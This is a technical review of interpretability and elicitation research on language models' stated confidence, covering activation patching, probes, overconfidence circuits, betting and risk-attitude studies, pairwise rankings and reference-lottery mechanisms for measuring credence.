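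Next, the researchers corrupted the answer by replacing its tokens with averages from other questions. The model's stated confidence fell to the lowest phrase. They then restored the original activations at one token in one layer, a method called patching. Restoring the line break recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none.

These results could also arise if the line break held a copy of the answer, so the researchers swapped line-break activations between questions. Stated confidence fell when a high-confidence question received activations from a low-confidence one, and rose in the reverse case. Both changes were larger than those caused by swapping activations between questions with similar confidence.

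Finally, they blocked particular tokens from using information from others. With a short prompt, cutting the last token off from the line break changed about 21% of ratings, compared with about 10% when they cut it off from a control token. Cutting the last token off from the question and answer had no more effect than the control. At earlier layers, cutting the line break off from the answer changed about 20% of ratings. The information therefore seems to flow from the answer to the line break and then to the rating. With the longer prompt, blocking the direct link had no effect, probably because the information also travelled through the tokens in between.

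The model was rereading its answer in these experiments, but a model computes the same activations for the same text whether it is reading or writing. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model automatically evaluates its answer while writing it. Patching and swapping gave similar results in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. But replacing the line-break activations with an average had no effect in Magistral, perhaps because the written reasoning carried the same information.

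The line break mattered both when Gemma stated its confidence in phrases and when it used numbers. Training that changes the stored evaluation could therefore affect both formats, while training that changes only how the model produces a number might not affect the phrases. A shared source doesn't guarantee that the two formats agree, though. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five smaller Qwen2.5 models and found a correlation of only 0.13 between confidence stated as an integer and confidence stated as one of five labels.

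### What the stored signal adds to token probabilities

Token probabilities predict Gemma's stated confidence poorly, which suggests that stated confidence isn't just a readout of them. Kumaran and colleagues summarized the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens in six ways, including their mean, minimum and variance. Together these explained 10.0% of the variance in stated confidence. The line-break activations explained another 38 percentage points. For comparison, the ratings Gemma gave to the same questions in an earlier run explained 40%.

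Steering, patching and averaging activations at the token just before the answer also had no effect on stated confidence. The model computes the probabilities for the answer's first token at this position. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that activations there explained 27 percentage points more of the variance in Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence than calibrated token probabilities did. But the interventions suggest that the model makes little use of the information in these activations when it states its confidence.

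This is good evidence that the model computes stated confidence separately from the likelihood of the answer string. It is weaker evidence that stated confidence is separate from P(True), which the six summaries didn't include. P(True) also comes after the answer, so it could draw on the same stored evaluation.

The information that stated confidence adds to token probabilities may be about whether the model will commit to its answer, not whether the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked four models multiple-choice questions and recorded their stated confidence and calibrated token probabilities. Later, each model had to decide whether to give its answer to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. The remainder predicted the decision with a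 median AUROC of 0.64, but its AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance.

The same pattern appeared inside Gemma 4 31B. Kumaran trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the model's activations just after the answer, before the model had seen the request to decide. The probes predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66.

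Training stated probabilities to match token probabilities might therefore remove the part of stated confidence that tracks what the model will do, and so widen the gap between what the model states and how it acts.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) compared stated confidence with an internal signal of accuracy in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using four sets of questions. One probe predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts. Another predicted the confidence the model would state if asked to rate its chances without answering. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variance and the second up to 85%.

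A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights define a direction in the space of activations. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine between the directions of the accuracy and confidence probes stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

That near-zero cosine is weaker evidence than it looks. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly orthogonal, and orthogonal probes can give correlated readings. If one probe reads only the first activation and the other only the second, their cosine is 0, but their readings will still rise and fall together whenever the two activations do.

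Miao and Ungar therefore ran a stronger test. They found ten directions that predicted accuracy and removed them from the activations. The confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explained variance. When they removed ten confidence directions instead, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%. The two sets of directions overlapped only slightly.

The cosine also depended on the prompt. With directions computed from differences between group averages, it reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and −0.63 when the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. Miao and Ungar attribute the reversal to interference from reasoning. But their combined prompt asked for the rating first, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

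These results concern accuracy, which is different from token probability. Kumaran directly compared the steering directions for stated confidence and token probability and found cosines of 0.35 to 0.48 in Gemma 4 31B and about 0.80 in Gemma 3 27B. The two signals can overlap a good deal, but the amount varies even within one model family.

Miao and Ungar also showed that the confidence direction affects the confidence a model states. They used the accuracy probe to choose a target for each question, then steered the stated confidence towards it. On mathematics problems, Mistral's ECE fell from 0.351 to 0.033 and Qwen's from 0.360 to 0.107. If the two signals are this separate, training could change a model's stated confidence while barely affecting its internal accuracy signal.

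### Circuits that inflate confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that make Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B confident in wrong answers. They took questions the models had answered wrongly, replaced the wrong answer in the prompt with the correct one, and kept the cases where confidence fell sharply, meaning that the model was more confident in its own mistake than in the correct answer.

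Researchers measured how strongly two models preferred high confidence numbers over low ones and estimated how much each connection between components contributed to that preference. Removing the 3,000 connections that contributed most eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference across the two models and two question sets. In Qwen, these connections were less than 0.6% of the total. The most important components were mainly in the middle and late layers and were largely the same for different sets of questions.

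This circuit seems to raise confidence in whatever answer the model has given, and a control experiment in Qwen showed that it does not detect errors. Replacing the model's answer with a plausible wrong answer lowered the preference for high numbers by 7.7, almost as much as the 8.5 for the true answer, and identified the same ten components. Only three of the circuit's top ten components were shared with the circuit for retrieving facts.

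Steering ten components away from overconfidence reduced ECE on one set of factual questions from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 in Llama. But in Llama, the stronger steering that lowered ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 also raised the mean squared error of the confidences from 0.146 to 0.161, which suggests that they became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Training that only weakens such a circuit could therefore bring average confidence closer to accuracy without improving that separation.

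### What probes can and cannot show

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain enough information to predict the probe's target. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe on an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model had an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities, so the activations supported better calibrated forecasts than the model gave. Forecasts the model stated at 0.93 came true only 70% of the time.

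A well-calibrated probe doesn't show that the model had already computed a better credence than the one it states. Researchers usually train such probes on labels marking which answers were right, so some of the calibration comes from those labels. A probe may also pick up simple features of the question. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. In 9 of 11 combinations of model and factual question set, a classifier using only the question's words did at least as well as the probe from the earliest layer where probing worked.

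Only interventions can show that the information a probe finds influences the model's output. Kumaran and colleagues could predict stated confidence from activations at the token after the line break, but steering at that token had no effect.

Even a well-calibrated probe can miss important errors. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on activations taken between a model's reasoning and its answer. For Qwen3-14B, the probe had an ECE of 0.015 on trivia questions, compared with 0.178 for stated confidence. But it mostly distinguished questions the model tended to get right from those it tended to get wrong. Its AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers to the same question was only 0.65. When the model chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question however the options were ordered, the probe's confidence still averaged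 0.67.

### Three ways training could produce agreement

Suppose a model's token probability and stated probability come from different internal signals. The model states 0.80 for both the Baikal claim and a claim about the Nile because the signal behind its stated probability is the same for both. Its token probabilities are 0.93 for the Baikal claim and 0.60 for the Nile claim. Training could bring the stated and token probabilities together by adjusting the last step from signal to probability, by making the stated probability depend on the signal behind the token probability, or by merging the two signals.

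Adjusting the last step changes only how the model turns b into a number. Since b is the same for both claims, the model must still state the same number for both. The best compromise is 0.765, which misses each token probability by 0.165. This kind of training works well only if b already differs between claims whenever a does.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports training that may have worked this way. Rewarding a model for accurate confidence reduced its ECE from 0.383 to 0.049. The model's activations stayed broadly similar, and the clearest changes were in how the late layers turned them into confidence numbers. But a measure of overall similarity could miss a change in a few activation directions, and Miao and Ungar's results suggest that stated confidence may depend on only a few directions.

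Rerouting makes the stated probability depend on a. The model can then state 0.93 for Baikal and 0.60 for the Nile while b stays the same. Xi and colleagues tried something similar, using their probe instead of token probabilities. They replaced the confidence numbers in a model's own answers with the probe's scores and trained the base version of the model on the result. On unfamiliar sets of questions, ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.113 and AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.783. The same training with the original numbers gave an AUROC of only 0.723. Because AUROC rose, the model must have learned distinctions from the new numbers that its old confidence lacked. The experiment doesn't show whether the trained model reads the same activations as the probe or learned another way to predict its scores.

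Merging combines a and b into one signal that controls both readings. The token probabilities may then move as well, and the model could give 0.93 and 0.60, 0.80 for both claims, or something in between. None of these training experiments demonstrates merging. Merging would probably require less change in Gemma 3, where the two directions already overlap heavily, than in Gemma 4.

The difference matters most for elicitation methods not used in training. If the model's bets also depend on the merged signal, they could become consistent with its stated probabilities without any training on bets. Rerouting the stated probability or adjusting the last step in computing it gives no such reason to expect the bets to change.

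## Bets and pairwise choices

A bet lets a researcher read a model's credence without asking for a number. Suppose the model gains r points if a claim is true and loses 1 point if it is false. With a credence of c, its expected gain is c × r − (1 − c). A risk-neutral model, which cares only about the expected number of points, accepts the bet when this gain is positive, and that happens when

c > 1/(r + 1).

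The threshold is 0.20 if a winning bet gains 4 points, 0.50 if it gains 1 point, and 0.80 if it gains 0.25 points. The researcher lowers this gain, r, until the model refuses the bet. A risk-neutral model with a credence of 0.70 in the Baikal claim would refuse once r fell below 0.43, because 1/(1 + 0.43) is about 0.70.

In practice, researchers try a few values of r and learn only which two thresholds the credence lies between. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* used gains of 2, 4, 9 and 19 points, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. A risk-neutral model would accept all four bets whether its credence was 40% or 95%, so these bets can't distinguish between credences above 33.3%.

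### How risk attitude distorts the reading

The formula fails if the model isn't risk-neutral. In the earlier Baikal example, a model that valued points by their square root would trade its 100-point ticket for 49 points, so its bet reading would be 0.49 although its credence is 0.70. For this model, the reading is always the square of the credence, so a credence of 0.95 gives a reading of 0.90. The gap between credence and reading is largest at a credence of 0.50, which gives a reading of 0.25.

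Bets on the opposite claim can expose the problem. The same model has a credence of 0.30 that the Baikal claim is false, but it values a ticket on the claim being false at 9 points. The readings from the two tickets, 0.49 and 0.09, add up to 0.58 instead of 1. Someone could buy the tickets from the model one at a time for 58 points and be certain of winning 100. A total well below 1 is therefore a sign of risk aversion, although incoherent credences could also produce it.

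It can help to make the stake small relative to the points the model already has. If the square-root model has 1 point and must stake all of it, it accepts the bet only if the gain is at least 1.04 points, and the formula again gives 0.49. If it has 100 points and stakes only 1, it accepts a gain of 0.430, and the formula gives 0.699. This works only if the model includes the points it already has when it evaluates the bet.

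Researchers can measure risk attitude separately by offering gambles with known chances. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens. A researcher who assumed risk neutrality would infer a credence of 7.57/20, or 0.38, in an outcome with a known 50% chance. GPT-5.6 valued the gamble at 9.49 tokens. This is as close to neutral as the test could show, because a model that prefers the gamble to a sure 9 tokens but takes a sure 10 scores about 9.5.

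Neutrality in this one gamble did not carry over to larger stakes. Mikaelson and colleagues also offered gambles in dollars that paid either half or one and a half times their expected value. Converting the models' choices into readings of the known 50% chance shows how much the stakes matter:

| Model | Reading when the expected value is $10 | Reading when it is $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.50 | 0.42 |
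| Claude Opus 5 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.40 | 0.26 |

Two smaller open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 0.04 of 0.50 throughout.

The choices also depended on who would receive the winnings. Kimi K3 valued the 20-token gamble at 9.60 tokens when playing for itself and at 7.76 when playing for a person. In more realistic scenarios, some models had reasons for caution that were not reflected in the payoffs. Claude Opus 5 noted that a risky pension fund had the higher expected return, but it chose the safe fund because retired teachers could not easily absorb a loss.

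Other studies also find caution. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), every model showed some risk aversion. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), most models took a gamble on only 11% to 38% of the trials where it had the same expected value as a sure payment. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a risk-neutral model has no preference between the two options, so even a slight habit of choosing the sure payment could produce it.

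A researcher could use gambles with known chances to correct the credences inferred from bets. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that their tests cannot separate a dislike of risk from a declining value of extra tokens, but the correction doesn't require separating them, because either one would lower the price of a bet. The correction does depend on whether the attitude measured in one setting holds in another. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) gives some support for this, since five of the six models kept nearly the same order of caution across three tasks. But Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested 54 models and found that the models' lottery choices did not predict how risky their advice was on people's real dilemmas.

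The safest correction would therefore use gambles with the same stakes, beneficiary and subject as the bet, at several different probabilities. Mikaelson and colleagues used only 50%, but people often treat very small and very large probabilities differently from moderate ones.

### Bets on the wrong side

Risk aversion can explain why a model bets less, but not why it backs the side it considers overpriced, so the choice of side is a better test of consistency than the size of the bet. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, used both measures to test GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small. They revised the paper in 2026, but these models are now several generations old.

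They started with a fair coin to check that the models could do the task. A market priced heads at either 0.25 or 0.75, and each model had $100 to bet. The prompt told the model to maximize either a linear or a logarithmic utility. With linear utility, the best choice is to bet everything on the underpriced side. With logarithmic utility, the best share of capital to bet on an underpriced "Yes" is

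(c − q)/(1 − q),

where c is the credence and q is the market's probability. For a fair coin priced at 0.25, this is 0.25/0.75, or about $33.

GPT-4o and both Gemini models placed the best bet in all four versions. GPT-4o mini and Mistral did so with linear utility and came within $21 of it with logarithmic utility. Llama always chose the right side but bet the wrong amount. Gemma chose the wrong side twice. One worked example in the logarithmic prompt wrongly gave a bet of $13.30 instead of the formula's $40, which may have affected the size of some bets.

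The main experiment used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all of which opened after the models' training data ended. The researchers read each model's credence from its stated probability and from the token probabilities of "T" and "F". In a separate prompt, they showed the model the market's probability and asked for a bet. One question asked whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027, and the market's probability was 0.454. A model with a credence of 0.60 should bet on "Yes". With logarithmic utility it should bet about $27, so a bet of $50 on "No" would be $77 away from the best bet.

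With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet than if they had never bet at all, or had bet as though every event had a 50% chance. In every version, each model bet on the side its credence favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often chose the wrong side in a majority of cases.

These errors were systematic. The sides a model chose under linear utility had a correlation of about 0.9 with those it chose under logarithmic utility, so its bets agreed with each other much better than with its probabilities.

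The betting prompt included the market's probability, which the confidence prompt did not. A sensible forecaster might treat this as evidence and move towards it, because at least 100 people had forecast each question. Such a move could explain smaller bets but not bets on the wrong side. If a model's credence is 0.60 and the market's probability is 0.454, moving part of the way towards the market leaves the model's credence above 0.454, so "Yes" is still the better bet.

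The size of the errors is harder to interpret. With linear utility, the best bet in this example is $100 on "Yes" at a credence of 0.46 and $100 on "No" at a credence of 0.45. When a model's credence is close to the market's probability, a little noise can therefore reverse the best bet. The rate of choosing the right side has the same weakness, because it counts close cases and clear ones equally.

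### Searching and giving way

Pal and colleagues also tested two kinds of behaviour that don't look like gambling. They asked 400 trivia questions and recorded each model's confidence. Then they asked the questions again, offered a search tool that would reliably give correct answers, and told the model to use it only if it was unsure.

The researchers sorted the questions into ten bins by confidence and calculated the rank correlation between confidence and the rate of answering without a search. This required no assumption about the confidence below which a model should search. A score of 1 means that the model searched less often in each bin than in the less confident bin before it. Most scores were positive but well below 1. Mistral's was close to zero with stated probabilities, and so was Llama's with token probabilities. Models often did not search even when their confidence was near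 zero.

In the other test, the researchers told a model that its answer was wrong and recorded whether it kept the answer. A consistent model should more often keep the answers it is more confident in. When the researchers measured confidence by token probabilities, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and GPT-4o mini 0.88, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.44. Llama scored 0.04 by that measure but 0.59 when they measured confidence by agreement among sampled answers. The same behaviour can therefore look inconsistent or fairly consistent depending on how confidence is measured.

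Prompting three open models to add a percentage confidence to their answers also raised their average score by 0.19 when the researchers measured confidence by sampling, but by only 0.01 when they used token probabilities.

Calibration did not reliably predict which models would act consistently. Across eight combinations of test and elicitation method, the rank correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17, ranging from −0.46 to 0.69. The correlation with task performance was higher, at 0.51. These estimates are imprecise because only seven models were tested, and with so few, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. Good calibration therefore doesn't guarantee consistent action, though the two may still be related.

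Pal and colleagues suggest two explanations for the belief–action gap. The elicitation methods may fail to capture the confidence that guides a model's actions, or the model may have no fixed confidence that guides them all. They think both are probably partly true. The gap may have narrowed since then. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, weaker models often required a higher probability when a choice looked like a bet, while the strongest models largely did not.

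### Whether incentives work on a model

Economists usually pay people in experiments according to their choices, so that a careless or dishonest choice loses them money. A language model can't spend its winnings, and one objection to using bets is that if the model has no reason to care about the points, its bets reveal no more than a stated probability does.

There is good evidence that promises of payment don't make models perform better. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks, such as adding numbers and solving sudokus. Offering money for correct answers had no detectable effect. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that neither tips nor threats meaningfully changed performance on difficult benchmarks. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), removing the payment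 scheme from the prompt lowered a measure of the consistency of GPT's choices by only 0.004.

But for the odds formula to work, a model only has to choose as if the described payoffs mattered, even if they don't make it try harder. Researchers can test whether it chooses this way. It should accept fewer bets as the odds get worse and require better odds for claims to which it gives lower credence. The coin toss was a test of this kind, and most of the models passed.

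Telling models that their choices have consequences can also change those choices. Mikaelson and colleagues told models that their tokens would determine how many computer processors they or another AI would get, how strongly someone would steer their behaviour, or how much money a person would receive. Eight of the nine models changed their choices in at least one case, and 18 of the 20 reliable changes were towards caution. It isn't clear whether the models treated the consequences as real. For a researcher trying to infer credences, adding consequences may do more harm than good, because it changes the attitude to risk that the inference depends on.

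*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) tested whether bets in a made-up currency carried information about confidence. Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max predicted whether six other models had correctly answered 100 mathematics and logic questions. In one condition the three models predicted only yes or no, and in the other they also staked between 1 and 100,000 "LLMCoin" on each prediction at even odds, starting with a million coins.

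The betting condition had slightly higher accuracy, 81.5% against 79.1%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The size of the stakes was more informative:

| Stake in coins | Number of bets | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

The stakes clearly contained information, even though the coins were worthless. But some of that information was probably easy to obtain. Four of the six models got at least 90% of the questions right, so a large stake on a strong model facing an easy question was likely to win. The experiment also didn't collect stated probabilities, so it can't show whether the stakes revealed more than a direct question would have.

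The stakes also don't translate directly into credences. At even odds, a risk-neutral model with enough coins would stake the maximum on any prediction with a credence above 0.50. A model with logarithmic utility and a single bet to make would stake a fraction 2c − 1 of its coins, where c is its credence, so it would stake 40% at a credence of 0.70. A researcher who doesn't know which rule the model follows can learn from the stakes which predictions it is surer of, but not how sure it is.

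Hypothetical bets can be informative, but they may not show how a model behaves when nothing looks like a bet. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are more consistent because they more often calculate expected values. Such a model may first estimate a probability in its reasoning and then apply the odds formula to it. Its bets will then match its stated probabilities, but partly because both answers come from the same kind of calculation. This match doesn't show whether the model also searches when it is unsure or defends an answer it is sure of, so Pal and colleagues' tests of searching and giving way are useful even though they don't produce a number for the credence.

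### Asking which of two answers is surer

A pairwise choice asks the model to compare two claims without using numbers or odds. If both claims carry the same prize, the model should bet on the one it considers more likely, whatever its attitude to risk. Reference lotteries have the same advantage. A researcher can also leave out the prize and ask which answer the model is surer of.

In *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025) gave five models up to 250 multiple-choice questions from each of 14 sets. They then paired each question with up to 15 others chosen at random, showed the model both questions with its own answers, and asked which one it was more confident it had answered correctly.

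The choices can be noisy or even circular, so the researchers turned them into scores with methods designed for ranking players in games. Elo, the system used in chess, gives every question 1,000 points to begin with. The predicted probability that question i beats question j is

1/(1 + 10^((s_j − s_i)/K)),

where s_i and s_j are their current scores and K is a constant. After each comparison, the winner gains K times the probability that it would lose, and the loser gives up the same amount. If K is 100, two new questions each have a 50% chance, so the winner rises to 1,050 and the loser falls to 950. If the same question wins again, it gains only 9 more points, because the method gave it a 91% chance. If it loses, it gives up 91 points.

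The Bradley–Terry method instead fits all the comparisons at once. It gives each question i a positive score s_i, and the probability that question i beats question j is s_i/(s_i + s_j). A question with a score of 3 should beat one with a score of 1 three times out of four.

Shrivastava and colleagues judged the scores by how well they identified answers to discard. They ranked the answers by confidence, calculated the accuracy of the most confident 10%, 20% and so on, and averaged the results. This average was 3.5 percentage points higher with the pairwise scores than with stated probabilities, and 1.7 points higher than with a method that combined several sampled answers and their stated confidences. The models' answers did not become more accurate.

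| Model | Gain over stated probability (points) | Gain over repeated sampling (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 | −0.1 |

These figures use whichever ranking method worked best for each model, which makes the pairwise approach look slightly better than it is, although the methods gave similar results. The models are also old. Part of the gain probably comes from breaking ties. In earlier work, GPT-4 stated a confidence of 0.9 for half of all questions, and a pairwise comparison forces the model to choose between two such answers.

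GPT-4o's average accuracy on this measure fell from 87.2% to 81.9% when the researchers hid the model's own answers and asked it which question was harder. Asking it to reason before choosing lowered accuracy slightly, from 87.2% to 86.8%, because it sometimes invented evidence for both answers.

### Why a ranking has no absolute scale

Suppose one model has credences of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 in three answers, and another has credences of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 in the same answers. Both will make the same pairwise choices, so no ranking method can distinguish them.

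The scores don't solve this problem, because adding 500 points to every Elo score, or doubling every Bradley–Terry score, leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. The gap between two scores doesn't measure the gap between two credences either, because it depends on how reliably the model prefers one answer to the other. If a model always chooses the answer it gives more credence, a pair with credences of 0.71 and 0.70 produces the same result as a pair with credences of 0.99 and 0.01.

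Shrivastava and colleagues rescaled their scores so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1. Rescaling keeps the answers in the same order, so it doesn't affect which ones to discard. But a score of 0.70 doesn't mean a 70% chance of being right, because the least confident answer always gets 0, even if the model is almost certain of it.

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) compared six models' confidence with their accuracy on questions about 37 programming languages. For one measure of overconfidence, it rescaled each model's pairwise scores to run from 0 to 1, averaged them, and subtracted the model's accuracy. Suppose one model gets 95% of its answers right and another gets 20% right, but both have an average rescaled score of 0.50. The first will seem underconfident by 0.45 and the second overconfident by 0.30, even though the pairwise choices contain no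 information about how confident either model is overall.

This could explain why the strongest models in the study looked underconfident on the pairwise measure. The finding that weaker models were overconfident is better supported, because it also appeared in the confidence they stated directly.

Comparisons with events of known probability would give the ranking a numerical scale. For example, if a model considers the Baikal claim more likely than a fair die landing on a number below five, but less likely than the die landing on any number except six, its credence in the claim is between 0.67 and 0.83.

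## Reference lotteries

A reference lottery can have any chance of winning, so it can measure a credence much more precisely than rolls of a die. In the examples below, the lottery and the bet on the claim both pay 100 points, and q is the lottery's chance of winning. The researcher changes q until the model switches from choosing one to choosing the other. The value of q at which it switches is the matching probability.

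### Finding the switch

The quickest way to find the switch is bisection. Each offer sets q at the middle of the remaining range, so every choice halves the range. A model with a credence of 0.70 that makes no mistakes would choose as follows:

| Choice | Lottery chance q | Model takes | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | Bet | 0.500–1.000 |
| 2 | 0.750 | Lottery | 0.500–0.750 |
| 3 | 0.625 | Bet | 0.625–0.750 |
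| 4 | 0.688 | Bet | 0.688–0.750 |
| 5 | 0.719 | Lottery | 0.688–0.719 |
| 6 | 0.703 | Lottery | 0.688–0.703 |
| 7 | 0.695 | Bet | 0.695–0.703 |

Seven choices shrink the range to 1/2⁷, or about 0.008, so they locate the matching probability to within 0.01.

However, bisection can't recover from a mistake. If the model mistakenly takes the lottery at the first offer, every later offer is below 0.50. The model then chooses the bet six times in a row, and the reading ends up just under 0.50. Offering every chance on a fixed grid several times takes many more choices, but it shows how noisy the model's choices are and whether it switches between the bet and the lottery only once.

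Economists often present the whole grid as a list. *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides by Healy (2026), describes a version with 100 rows. Each row offers a choice between $8 if an event happens and $8 with a stated chance, which rises from 1% in the first row to 100% in the last. The participant chooses in every row, and the experimenter then draws one row at random and pays according to the choice there. Someone who switches from the event to the stated chance at the wrong row gets the option they like less in some rows and gains nothing in the others.

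### Why the value of the prize cancels

The prize is the same in both options, so it makes no difference how much the model values it. If c is the model's credence, u(100) is the value it puts on 100 points and losing is worth zero, the model is indifferent when

c·u(100) = q·u(100), so q = c.

Distortions of probability can cancel in the same way. Suppose the model treats every probability x as if it were w(x), exaggerating small chances and playing down large ones. If it distorts its own credence c and the lottery's stated chance q alike, it switches when w(c) = w(q), which still means q = c.

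Researchers can also test the derivation by varying the prize. If the prize cancels, the model should switch at the same chance whether it can win 10 points or 10,000.

### Asking for the number directly

A researcher can also ask the model to name its matching probability, r, and use a random draw so that the model does best by answering honestly. The researcher draws q at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If q is below r, the model keeps its bet on the claim. Otherwise, it gets a lottery that it wins with probability q.

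The model keeps the bet with probability r and then wins with probability c, which contributes rc to its chance of winning. With probability 1 − r it gets a lottery instead. The chances of these lotteries run from r to 1 and average (1 + r)/2, so they contribute (1 − r)(1 + r)/2. The total chance of winning is

rc + (1 − r²)/2.

The derivative of the chance of winning with respect to r is c − r, so the chance is highest at r = c. A model with a credence of 0.70 wins with probability 0.745 if it reports 0.70, and with probability 0.725 if it reports 0.50 or 0.90.

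q has to be drawn at random. If it were always 0.50, every report above 0.50 would have the same result, so the model would have no reason to choose one over another.

Massoni, Gajdos and Vergnaud (2014), in *Confidence measurement in the light of signal detection theory*, prove the same result without averaging, by showing that a false report never helps, whatever q is drawn. If the model's credence is 0.70 and it reports 0.50, the false report matters only when q falls between the two. The model then gets, for example, a 60% lottery instead of a bet to which it assigns a 70% chance. If it reports 0.90, it may keep the bet when it could have had an 80% lottery.

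The penalty for a small lie is tiny, though. A report that is wrong by d lowers the chance of winning by d²/2, so an error of 0.10 lowers it by half a percentage point.

This mechanism is closely related to the quadratic scoring rule, which gives a reward of 1 − (r − y)². Halving that reward, adding half a point if the claim is true, and using the total as the chance of winning gives the formula above. Paying in chances removes the effect of risk attitude because, when the only outcomes are winning a prize and not winning it, anyone who wants the prize wants the highest chance of getting it. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance*, present this as a general principle for eliciting honest opinions from people whose attitude to risk is unknown.

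Models may still give different results when they name a number than when they choose between options. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a blog post, reports an experiment with 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. The models tended to choose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants did. Matching probabilities may reduce this problem, because Shubatt and Yang found that aggregate reversals disappeared when people valued lotteries in probabilities rather than prices.

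### From Ramsey to Karni

Ramsey had to measure a person's beliefs and values together, without knowing either in advance. As *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) explains, he began with an event that the person considers as likely as not. If someone would get the better of two prizes if the event happens and the worse one if it doesn't, and they are indifferent to swapping the prizes, their credence in the event must be one half, however much they value each prize. The same idea extends to a raffle with n tickets that the person considers equally likely to win. The probability that one of the first k tickets wins is k/n, and the researcher can compare any other event with this one.

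Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how to derive a person's probabilities from their preferences without assuming known chances. Healy points out that this requires knowing the person's preferences among all possible bets, which would take far too many questions. Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann added lotteries with known chances to the theory in 1963, so one comparison with the right lottery can identify a credence.

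Edi Karni's 2009 mechanism uses a random draw to make truthful reports optimal whatever the person's attitude to risk. In its declarative form, the participant states a probability. In its clock form, the lottery's chance of winning rises until the participant switches to it. Hao and Houser (2011) found that the clock form was more accurate when enough of the participants were naive. This is a reason to use a series of choices with language models too, since a model may not work out which report is best.

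### When the matching probability is not the credence

The prize has to be worth the same whether or not the claim is true. Suppose the claim is that a patient's tumour is malignant, and the model values points only half as much if they come with bad news. Let t be the prize's value if the claim is true and f its value if the claim is false. The bet is worth c·t. The lottery can pay out in either case, so it is worth q·(c·t + (1 − c)·f). The model therefore switches at

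q = c·t / (c·t + (1 − c)·f).

If the credence is 0.40 and t is half of f, the matching probability is 0.25. Claims about lakes are safer for testing than claims about tumours.

Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown chances, causes a more general problem, because the chance in the lottery is known and the chance that the claim is true is not. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment has one urn with 50 black and 50 white balls, and another with black and white balls in unknown proportions. *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017) reports that about 60% of people prefer to bet on the known urn whichever colour wins. A review it cites, by Oechssler and Roomets, found a median of 59% across 39 studies. No single credence can explain this preference, because black and white can't both have a chance below one half in the unknown urn.

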